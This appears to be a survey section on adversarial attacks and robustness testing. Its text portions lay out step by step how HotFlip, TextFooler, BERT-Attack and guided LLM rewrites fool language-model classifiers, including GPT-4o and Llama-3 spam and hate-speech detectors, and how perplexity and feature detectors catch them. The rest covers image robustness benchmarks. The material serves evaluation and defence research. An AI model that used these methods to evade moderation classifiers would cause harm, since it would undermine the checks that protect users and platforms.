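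A white-box attacker can still use gradients, as Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues showed in *HotFlip* (2017). Their method represents each character as a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character in the text is 1, and all others are 0. Replacing character a with character b changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the effect is

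change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One news report in the HotFlip tests described a township celebrating its birthday in a mood of optimism. Suppose that at the last letter of "mood", the gradient is 0.3 for "d", 1.8 for "P" and 2.0 for "n". The estimated increase in loss is then 1.5 for "mooP" and 1.7 for "moon". HotFlip rejects "moon" because swapping in a real word is more likely to change the meaning, so it chooses "mooP". In the actual test, this change switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

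The estimate can be well off because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a substitution is a full step. In an image, the attacker could take a smaller step, but a character in a text cannot be changed only partway from "d" to "P". HotFlip therefore uses the gradient only to rank the candidates. A single forward and backward pass scores every possible swap, whereas testing each one in a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 would take 13,800 forward passes. To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the ten most promising sequences.

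On average, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters to fool the classifier. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%, so the misspellings rarely kept people from recognizing the topic. But the misspellings are easy to spot, and the spelling and grammar checker in the previous section filtered out most examples from a similar attack.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether training on small shifts to the embeddings protects against real edits. This training reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98.2% to 87.4%, while training on actual character swaps reduced it to 69.3%.

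Swapping whole words requires stricter rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not swap common function words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the film reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. Some replaced a positive word in a negative review with a stronger one, such as "nice" with "wonderful".

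### Searching for synonyms

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), needs no gradient, only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's confidence in the true label falls. Rank the words by this fall, ignoring function words such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings and keep those with the same part of speech.
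3. Try each one in the sentence, and reject it if a separate network judges that the sentence's meaning has changed too much.
4. If any remaining candidate flips the label, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and move on to the next word.

One negative review described characters in "contrived situations" who were "totally" estranged from reality. Suppose that deleting "contrived" lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, while deleting "characters" lowers it only to 0.93. The attack then starts by replacing "contrived". In the published example, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

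Jin and colleagues attacked several classifiers, including BERT, a 2018 language model trained to predict hidden words, which they then trained further for each task.

| Task | BERT's accuracy before | BERT's accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
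| Entailment | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

The ranking in step 1 is essential. When the attack chose words at random instead, BERT's accuracy on entailment fell only to 59.2%.

TextFooler is designed to make few changes, but it does not look for the smallest possible set. It never checks whether a later substitution made an earlier one unnecessary. Its word lists can also supply substitutes that change the correct answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a picture caption about a running "kid" in a red hat entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, so replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the answer. The same swap would probably leave the label of a film review unchanged, so no single list of safe synonyms can work for every task.

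### Letting a language model propose the words

Attacks such as BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit at a chosen point in the sentence. This favours fluent sentences but doesn't ensure that they keep the original meaning, because "bad" fits most of the places where "good" does. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a synonym dictionary to filter out antonyms when they ran BERT-Attack. The same problem occurs with images when a generator turns one digit into another.

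Searches over latent codes also exist for text. Zhao and colleagues sampled codes at random, while T3, one of the attacks in *Adversarial GLUE*, uses gradients to change the code that an autoencoder assigns to a sentence's grammatical tree. The resulting change to the text can be as small as a word swap. In one entailment example, T3 changed "has" to "had" in a sentence about Jobs never letting an idea go, and the classifier then labeled the sentence as entailing that Jobs never held on to an idea for long.

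Attacks that use diffusion models have had little testing on text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found four papers that use them against text or language models, compared with eighteen against image classifiers. Much of the research on attacking language models is now about getting past the safeguards of chat models, which is a different problem from making a classifier mislabel a text.

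Newer language models can also rewrite a whole passage. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested such rewrites on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two language models from 2024 that detected spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news using only instructions, without training on the task. An older attack, which adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without guidance, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts. Rewrites guided by an analysis of the classifier's answer succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B.

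Unlike HotFlip and TextFooler, the older attack does not search for the most damaging edit, so these figures do not show that small edits no longer work on large language models. The success rates for rewrites also depend on another language model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama gave high similarity scores to many rewrites that contained only fragments of the original. A fragment of a spam message may no longer be spam, so "not spam" could be the correct label. Both target models are more than two years old, and their successors may respond differently.

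### How many attacked sentences survive a human check?

Wang and colleagues built *Adversarial GLUE* by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks and filtering the machine-made examples. They report in the abstract that about 90% of these examples either changed the meaning or misled people. Detailed figures for five word-level attacks show that automatic filters removed most of the discarded examples before anyone read them.

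One filter removed examples that fooled the model under attack but not two others. These made up 41% to 64% of all examples, depending on the task. Another filter removed a further 16% to 39%, in which more than 15% of the words had changed. An example removed by either filter could still be valid. For instance, a clear sentence that fools only one model is still an adversarial example for that model.

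Five annotators read each remaining example. They had to give the original label by majority vote, with at least four in agreement. Dividing the number of examples they rejected by the number they saw gives a better measure of quality:

| Task | Rejected: TextBugger (typos) | Rejected: TextFooler (synonyms) | Rejected: BERT-Attack (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 22% | 63% | 52% |
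| Entailment, MNLI | 35% | 78% | 80% |
| Entailment, RTE | 26% | 57% | 68% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 54% | 75% | 76% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 45% | 71% | 83% |

Typos preserved the label best on every task, although they are the most obvious changes. BERT-Attack preserved it less well than TextFooler on every task except sentiment, so substituting words with high probability under a language model was no safer than substituting synonyms from a list.

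The rule would also reject some unaltered sentences. Annotators were 80% to 89% accurate on these during training, depending on the task. If their mistakes were independent, the rule would reject between 9% and 25% of them. The rejection rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are far higher, but some of the rejections for typos may have little to do with the attack.

Before this check, people agreed about as little on T3's examples as on TextFooler's. The average Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for T3, 0.22 for TextFooler and 0.43 for TextBugger. Searching a latent code therefore did not clearly help keep labels unambiguous.

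#### Natural wording and correct labels

An altered review can read fluently and still have the wrong label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read reviews altered by nine attacks. They gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews but only 55.4% of BAE's and the same share of CLARE's, little better than guessing between positive and negative. Yet they suspected a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's reviews, compared with 50.6% of BAE's and 55.9% of CLARE's. They also suspected 21.4% of unaltered reviews.

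Jin and colleagues' own evaluation of TextFooler had been more favourable. Their judges gave the original and altered sentences the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of entailment examples, and rated the altered sentences almost as grammatical as the originals. But each task had only two judges and 100 sentences.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that 38% of the changes made by two synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers used human ratings to set tighter limits on meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) traces some of the errors to attacks that take synonyms from a dictionary without checking which sense of the word the sentence uses.

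Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Some of these attacks may have kept the true label, since replacing "excellent" with "decent" changes a review's meaning but leaves it positive. Still, the results suggest that much of BERT's apparent weakness came from poor substitutions.

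### Perplexity as a warning sign

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The surprise of a word is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it after the preceding words. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If four words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is 5.6. If a misspelling lowers the last probability to 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 56. In a text of 200 words, the same misspelling would raise perplexity by only about 5%, because perplexity is averaged over all the words. A filter may therefore miss a few edits in a long review.

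HotFlip ranks replacements by the classifier's loss alone, so it often selects characters or words that are improbable in context. Replacements generated by a language model are probable under that model, which keeps perplexity low. Adding a fluency term to a gradient attack may not lower perplexity as much. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares GBDA, a gradient attack with such a term, with BAE-R, which takes replacements from a language model. GBDA's texts had higher perplexity on four of five tasks, such as 747 versus 259 on RTE. The comparison is only approximate because the two attacks succeeded on different shares of the texts.

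The same paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether an attack is imperceptible. GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". A perplexity filter would therefore reject the harmless typo before it rejected the sentence with the opposite meaning.

Fluent adversarial texts can evade such a filter completely. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tests whether perplexity can detect documents that language models wrote to mislead question-answering systems. It reports the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial document scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.548 on Natural Questions, which covers general topics, and 0.760 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. On FiQA, a set of financial texts, it was only 0.197, because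 the adversarial documents had a lower average perplexity (11.4) than the genuine ones (20.1). Rejecting documents with low perplexity instead would catch more attacks but also remove the most fluent genuine documents.

Detectors that examine the classifier's hidden features do better on word substitutions. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a normal distribution to the features of each class and flagged texts with a low probability, much like the Mahalanobis detector for images. This method had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, ahead of GPT-2's perplexity and a detector based on rare words.

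*Alert-ME* (2023) reports that, across several classification tasks, a trained detector missed 3.6% to 13.6% of adversarial texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 5% of ordinary ones. As with image detectors, most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare. The attacks in these tests replaced individual words, so the error rates may not apply to passages that a language model has rewritten completely.

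## Which method gives the more useful robustness tests?

Researchers use robustness tests to expose a defence that does not work, to compare models on one scale, to find failures that will occur in use, and to supply training data that repairs a model. Gradient attacks with a norm limit are better for exposing failed defences and comparing models. Generative searches seem better for finding failures that will occur in use, provided that people check the images. For repair, the choice depends on which failures a developer wants to remove.

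### Exposing a defence that does not work

Most papers on defences claim some level of robust accuracy within a stated norm limit. An adversarial example within that limit shows that the defence fails on one image, and researchers can use a gradient attack to check thousands of images without collecting human labels. The main risk is that a weak attack makes a useless defence look strong.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many such errors on two features of the usual PGD test, its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which leaves the tester no settings to tune:

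- APGD, their self-adjusting version of PGD, with cross-entropy
- APGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries

APGD starts with a step size of twice the limit ε. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then resumes from the best image so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41 and 57 and then at shorter intervals, so the attack searches widely before refining.

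The new loss divides one gap between logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third-largest logit)

Suppose the logits are 10 for the true class and 6 and 2 for two other classes. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the classifier's answers nor this loss. Under cross-entropy, the same multiplication would make the gradient vanish, as defensive distillation did. Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD became effective once they divided the logits by a constant.

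In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. A late-2020 copy of RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists four CIFAR-10 defences with robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. All four classified at least 89% of unmodified images correctly, so ordinary testing would not have revealed their lack of robustness.

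A latent search usually cannot refute a claim of robustness within a norm limit, because its images tend to lie outside that limit, as the generated digits that fooled certified classifiers did. It could refute a claim of robustness to natural variation, but the claim would first have to specify a generator and a limit on the latent code.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only models with useful gradients, a deterministic output and no optimisation loop at test time, which rules out purifiers such as DiffPure. The *RobustBench* paper also invites adaptive attacks, so that new defences do not specialise in resisting AutoAttack.

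### Comparing models on one scale

Models can be compared on a common scale only if they are all tested with the same attack under the same limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench across four tests. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the most robust model keeps 75.28% accuracy, compared with 65.87% for the leader in late 2020. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may no longer include the best current methods.

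RobustBench also lists accuracy on unmodified images, but not the accuracy that an ordinary model would reach. Bunzel calculated the difference between the two in several ways. The last column below compares each robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same architecture, where a published figure exists.

| Test | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same architecture |
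|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much robustness reduces performance, because the ordinary model often has a better architecture. Comparing models with the same architecture removes this difference, though their training recipes may still differ. Even so, the reduction is substantial, and a single robustness score does not show it.

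The scale is also less reliable for the highest-scoring models. Bartoldson and colleagues had people check the images that fooled a leading CIFAR-10 model, and 28% no longer clearly showed their original object. A gap of a point or two between leading models could therefore reflect how they label unclear images.

Generative tests have no comparable scale. The success rate depends on the generator, the limit on the latent code, the search method and the rule for accepting an image. Researchers could standardize all four, but a model might then do well because the chosen generator never produces the images it gets wrong. Publishing a fixed set of adversarial images would not solve this, because a search against one model finds that model's errors and may miss those of other models.

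### Matching the test to the attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in 2018 that a security test should begin with what a real attacker wants and can do. They distinguished attackers who must make an imperceptible change to a given input from those who must only preserve its content, those who must only avoid suspicion, and those who can submit any input. They found no convincing real case that required an imperceptible change. For instance, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over.

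They also pointed out that an attacker who may choose any input can try ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake. Robust training can help this attacker. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.4% of unmodified test images, while the best ordinary model mislabels 0.5%. An attacker drawing images at random would need about 16 attempts on average against the robust model and 200 against the ordinary one.

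Supporters of norm-bounded tests reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. Every norm-bounded adversarial example is also an unrestricted one, so a model that fails a norm-bounded test cannot be secure against an attacker with more freedom. This argument holds if the attacker can control individual pixel values, as when uploading a file. It is weaker for a sign seen through a camera, because the attacker may not be able to produce the exact perturbation in the camera's image.

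A minimum requirement also says little about what lies beyond it. PGD training, for example, gave little protection against latent searches.

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, the bird-and-bicycle contest that Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed, began with a warm-up against a fixed set of attacks, including rotations, shifts and black-box pixel changes. A model trained with TRADES led the warm-up leaderboard in early 2019. Once defences had solved the warm-up, the organisers planned to open the contest to arbitrary attackers and pay prizes. No result from the open stage appears to have been published, so the challenge did not establish whether any model could withstand unrestricted attackers.

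### Predicting failures on ordinary photographs

Many failures in use involve no attacker and happen, for example, because the camera, location or season differs from those in the training data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes, including norm-bounded attacks, predicts accuracy under such natural shifts.

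More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so raw accuracy on those photographs would not isolate the effect of robust training. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. If models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on a new dataset, a 75% model that scores 66% has an effective robustness of three points.

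"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main technique that improved robustness to natural shifts, and it helped only in some cases. A model's score on norm-bounded attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle new photographs.

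Later work also found a possible harm from adversarial training. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained models on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. Such a model may fail when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place. *OODRobustBench* (2023), a study of 706 robust models, found that robust accuracy on the original data strongly predicted robust accuracy on shifted data, although robust accuracy fell sharply under the shift. Norm-bounded tests thus predict the results of later norm-bounded tests better than they predict ordinary accuracy under a shift.

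Generative tests seem better for finding natural failures, since on-manifold errors resemble the errors in a test set. But a generator trained only on daytime photographs would be little help in finding failures at night.

### Checking whether the failures are usable

Software engineers use both families to test classifiers before release. They need images that are valid and keep their label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five tools on these two criteria:

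- DeepXplore adds patches or changes the brightness of an image.
- DLFuzz adds slight pixel noise.
- Sinvad changes one number at a time in a latent code.
- Feature Perturbations alters the output of a generator's early layers.
- DeepJanus converts a digit to a vector drawing and moves its control points.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images of pizza for ImageNet. Two of the 220 human assessors judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded any image whose assessors disagreed about its validity. The last column below estimates the share of usable failures by multiplying validity by label preservation.

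| Dataset | Tool | Valid, according to people | Valid images that kept their label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
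| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two pixel tools produced a larger share of usable failures than the two generative tools on both digit datasets. Sinvad's SVHN images show that a valid image is not always a useful test. People recognised 90% of them as house numbers, but fewer than one in ten of those still showed a 5, so in most cases the classifier was right to change its prediction.

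The ImageNet results are much less certain. They come from 20 images per tool and a single class, and the assessors agreed on the validity of only half of Sinvad's images. Recognisable images may also be unrealistic. Riccio and Tonella note that a working camera would rarely produce pixel noise like DLFuzz's, so they consider pixel tools more relevant to security testing than to testing ordinary operation.

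#### Automated checks

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training data and reject images that the VAE reconstructs badly. SelfOracle sets its threshold from the reconstruction errors on training images, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. DAIV uses the threshold that best separates the training data from an unrelated dataset, such as clothing pictures for a digit classifier.

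| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV, agreement with people | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle, agreement with people | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The averages hide large errors in both directions. On MNIST, SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people accepted, because the images' backgrounds were not completely black. On SVHN, both validators rejected all 46 DeepJanus house numbers that people accepted, which were black and white. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including Sinvad pictures that people saw as meaningless patchworks.

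These checks measure resemblance to the training data, so they favour tools that use a similar generative model. They also ignore the label. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's SVHN images, so if an evaluation had relied on them, most of the failures it reported would have been correct classifications.

### Comparing VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

Riccio and Tonella's tools differed in their search methods as well as their generators. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search for a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. It needs no gradients:

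1. Start from a code whose image the classifier labels correctly, and make 25 randomly altered copies.
2. Decode them, and score each by the classifier's confidence in the intended class minus its highest confidence in any other.
3. Stop if a score is negative, because the classifier has then made a mistake.
4. Otherwise keep the ten codes with the lowest scores, combine and alter them to refill the group, and repeat up to 250 times.

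They began with 100 seeds for each generator and task, discarded those the classifier already mislabelled, and ran the search with a small and a large starting step. Pairs of assessors from a pool of 364 then judged the failures. The table gives the number of usable failures, meaning images that both assessors accepted as valid and that kept their intended label.

| Task | VAE, small and large step | GAN, small and large step | Diffusion, small and large step |
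|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 and 36 | 5 and 42 | 6 and 12 |
| SVHN | 7 and 8 | 5 and 15 | 15 and 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 29 and 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 and 9 | 23 and 23 | 39 and 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 21 and 15 | 36 and 44 | 65 and 63 |

Diffusion did best on complex photographs, and the GAN did best on digits with the large step. Part of diffusion's advantage may come from its training data rather than its design, because Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned an existing Stable Diffusion model but trained the others on each classifier's own dataset. The VAE's low ImageNet counts largely reflect its poor images, since the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas before any search.

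Raw success rates would have given a misleading ranking. With the large step on MNIST, the diffusion search fooled the classifier starting from all 87 usable seeds, but only 12 of the resulting images were usable failures. Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that larger steps generally harm validity or labels, but on SVHN the diffusion model's usable failures fell from 15 to 4 with the larger step.

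### What a usable failure costs

If people reject most of the images, the time needed to make one image is a poor measure of the time needed to get a usable failure. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the time per usable failure for the large step, based on Maryam and colleagues' figures. The number of images generated is the number of seeds times the average number of rounds times 25. Multiplying this by the time per image and dividing by the number of usable failures gives the estimate.

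| Task | Generator | Images people check per usable failure | Generation time per usable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 2.8 | 1.2 seconds |
| MNIST | GAN | 2.3 | 4.4 seconds |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 7.3 | 78 minutes |
| SVHN | VAE | 8.3 | 23 seconds |
| SVHN | GAN | 5.5 | 10 seconds |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 23.8 | 2.6 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 9.8 | 12 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 13.8 | 15 seconds |
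| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 2.4 | 26 minutes |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 1.6 | 0.6 seconds |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 3.7 | 50 seconds |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 1.9 | 10 minutes |
| Pizza | VAE | 1.7 | 1.3 seconds |
| Pizza | GAN | 2.3 | 56 seconds |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 1.2 | 12 minutes |

On CIFAR-10, diffusion uses far more computing time than the GAN but needs about a sixth as many human checks, so it could be cheaper if those checks cost more than computing. The computing estimates assume that the published times are for single images, and they leave out training. Including training can make the GAN the method that uses more computing time. The ImageNet GAN took 15 days to train, while fine-tuning the diffusion model took half an hour, although someone else had already trained the original model.

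Norm-bounded attacks usually take much less computing time. In the comparison by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, the pixel-space attacks were at least eight times as fast as the diffusion attacks. Researchers can also normally skip human checks, but DLFuzz's 48% on SVHN shows that images altered with pixel noise can need them too, at least when the images are small and blurry.

### A direct comparison on LiDAR scans

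Self-driving cars often use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) compared both families of adversarial examples on networks that label every pixel of a scan as road, car, pavement and so on. A diffusion model builds a scene from a map of labels, and in the second half of denoising, the attack moves the latent code along the gradient of the labelling network's loss.

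The comparison attacks add norm-bounded perturbations to unattacked scenes from the same diffusion model. SegPGD is a version of PGD for semantic segmentation. The table shows the relative fall in mean intersection over union, which measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap. FRID is a version of FID for LiDAR, and unattacked scenes scored 106.9.

| Attack | Fall on the network attacked | Fall on another network | FRID |
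|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, moderate strength | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, high strength | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, limit 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 109.8 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues emphasise that moderate diffusion transferred better than SegPGD with the 0.004 limit at a similar FRID. But SegPGD with the 0.016 limit damaged both networks more than even the high-strength diffusion attack did, and its FRID was lower. By these measures, the gradient attack was the stronger test. However, FRID may be insensitive to fine noise, and neither attack had to produce a scene that a real sensor could record.

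A more serious problem is that the two networks, which were trained on real scans, scored only 9.19 and 18.91 out of 100 on the unattacked scenes. A fall of 46.8% from 9.19 is only 4.3 points, so these results are weak evidence about failures on real roads.

### How often a failure occurs

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. Suppose a classifier errs on one in a million of a generator's images. A good search may find an error within minutes, while random sampling would need about a million images on average. The same search may also find an error in a second classifier that errs on one image in a hundred, even though the two error rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

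Random sampling from the generator also estimates how often the classifier fails. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 codes from the generator's usual distribution, and the classifier's label differs from the intended class on 150 of the resulting images. If people confirm that 90 of these are real errors, the estimated failure rate is 0.9%, with a 95% margin of about 0.2 percentage points. The tester should also check a sample of the other images, since the generator and classifier may have made the same mistake.

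If a model makes no errors on n random samples, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The network trained on concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million random samples, which gives a bound of 0.000015%, but a search still found errors. Both results matter because an attacker cares whether a nearby error exists, while an ordinary user cares how often errors will occur.

Sampling can also measure how often errors occur within a norm limit. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, which concerns how likely a random perturbation is to cause an error rather than whether any perturbation can. But random pixel noise may be as unlike the inputs a model receives in use as the worst perturbation is.

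#### Reusing a natural change on new images

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) combines a search with a measure closer to a failure rate. A language model proposes edits to a photograph's background, weather, or materials and colours, and an image editor carries them out. The search uses the classifier's confidence scores to refine the best edit, and it also tries combining edits. It can submit at most 100 images to the classifier.

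They then took the edits that had fooled Swin, a transformer, and applied them unchanged to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. In the table, the unguided version omits the three categories, the feedback, and the combining of edits. Adv-Inc is an older network with adversarial training.

| Classifier | Success of a new search | Average queries | Errors on new photographs, reused edits | Errors on new photographs, unguided edits |
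|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 49.5% | 33.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 33.8% | 25.1% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 36.7% | 27.5% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 31.6% | 25.1% |
| Adv-Inc | 97.7% | 6.1 | 58.0% | 41.3% |

A new search fooled Swin on 89.3% of photographs, but the edits it found caused errors on only 36.7% of new ones. The 36.7% figure better indicates how widely a weakness applies, but it includes photographs that Swin would have mislabelled without any edit, and the published results do not give that baseline. The comparison with unguided edits also slightly favours the full method, because a class with no successful edit counts as having no errors.

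Adversarial training did not protect Adv-Inc, which had the highest error rates of the five models. Each search took 26 seconds, compared with 132 to 1,052 seconds for four earlier query-based attacks. But a language model, rather than people, judged whether each edited image looked plausible and still showed its subject, so the time needed to find each usable failure is unknown.

Even with a reliable error rate for an edit, we need to know how often the change it makes appears in real use to estimate its effect on the overall error rate. Suppose fog raises a classifier's error rate from 25% to 50%, and fog appears in 2% of the photographs it will receive. Fog then adds half a percentage point to the overall error rate. The 2% has to come from data about real use, because neither the search nor the generator can supply it.

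### Supplying data for repair

Training on one kind of adversarial example mostly protects against that kind. A developer worried about small pixel changes should therefore train on norm-bounded examples, and one worried about natural variation should train on generated or edited images. Training on norm-bounded examples has usually reduced accuracy on ordinary images, as Bunzel's gaps show, while on-manifold training has sometimes increased it.

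Wrong labels do more harm when a developer uses failures to repair a classifier than when people read about them in a report. If a developer had trained on Sinvad's valid SVHN failures with their intended labels, about 91% of those labels would have been wrong, and the classifier would have learned to call other digits "5". Human checks can remove mislabeled images, but they limit the size of the repair set.

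Speed matters too, because adversarial training needs new examples as the classifier changes. A run that makes 100 passes through 50,000 images needs five million examples. At 26 seconds each, the natural-edit search would take about four years on one processor. AT-GAN's retrained generator could produce five million digits in under 17 minutes, not counting the time to retrain it or check the labels.

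A developer can avoid most of this computing time by using the slow search only to find a weakness. If the search shows that a classifier fails on boats in fog, the developer can collect or generate many foggy pictures of boats for training without attacking each one. Song, Go and Jung leave training on their edits to future work, so their results do not show whether such a repair would last or only move the errors to other conditions.
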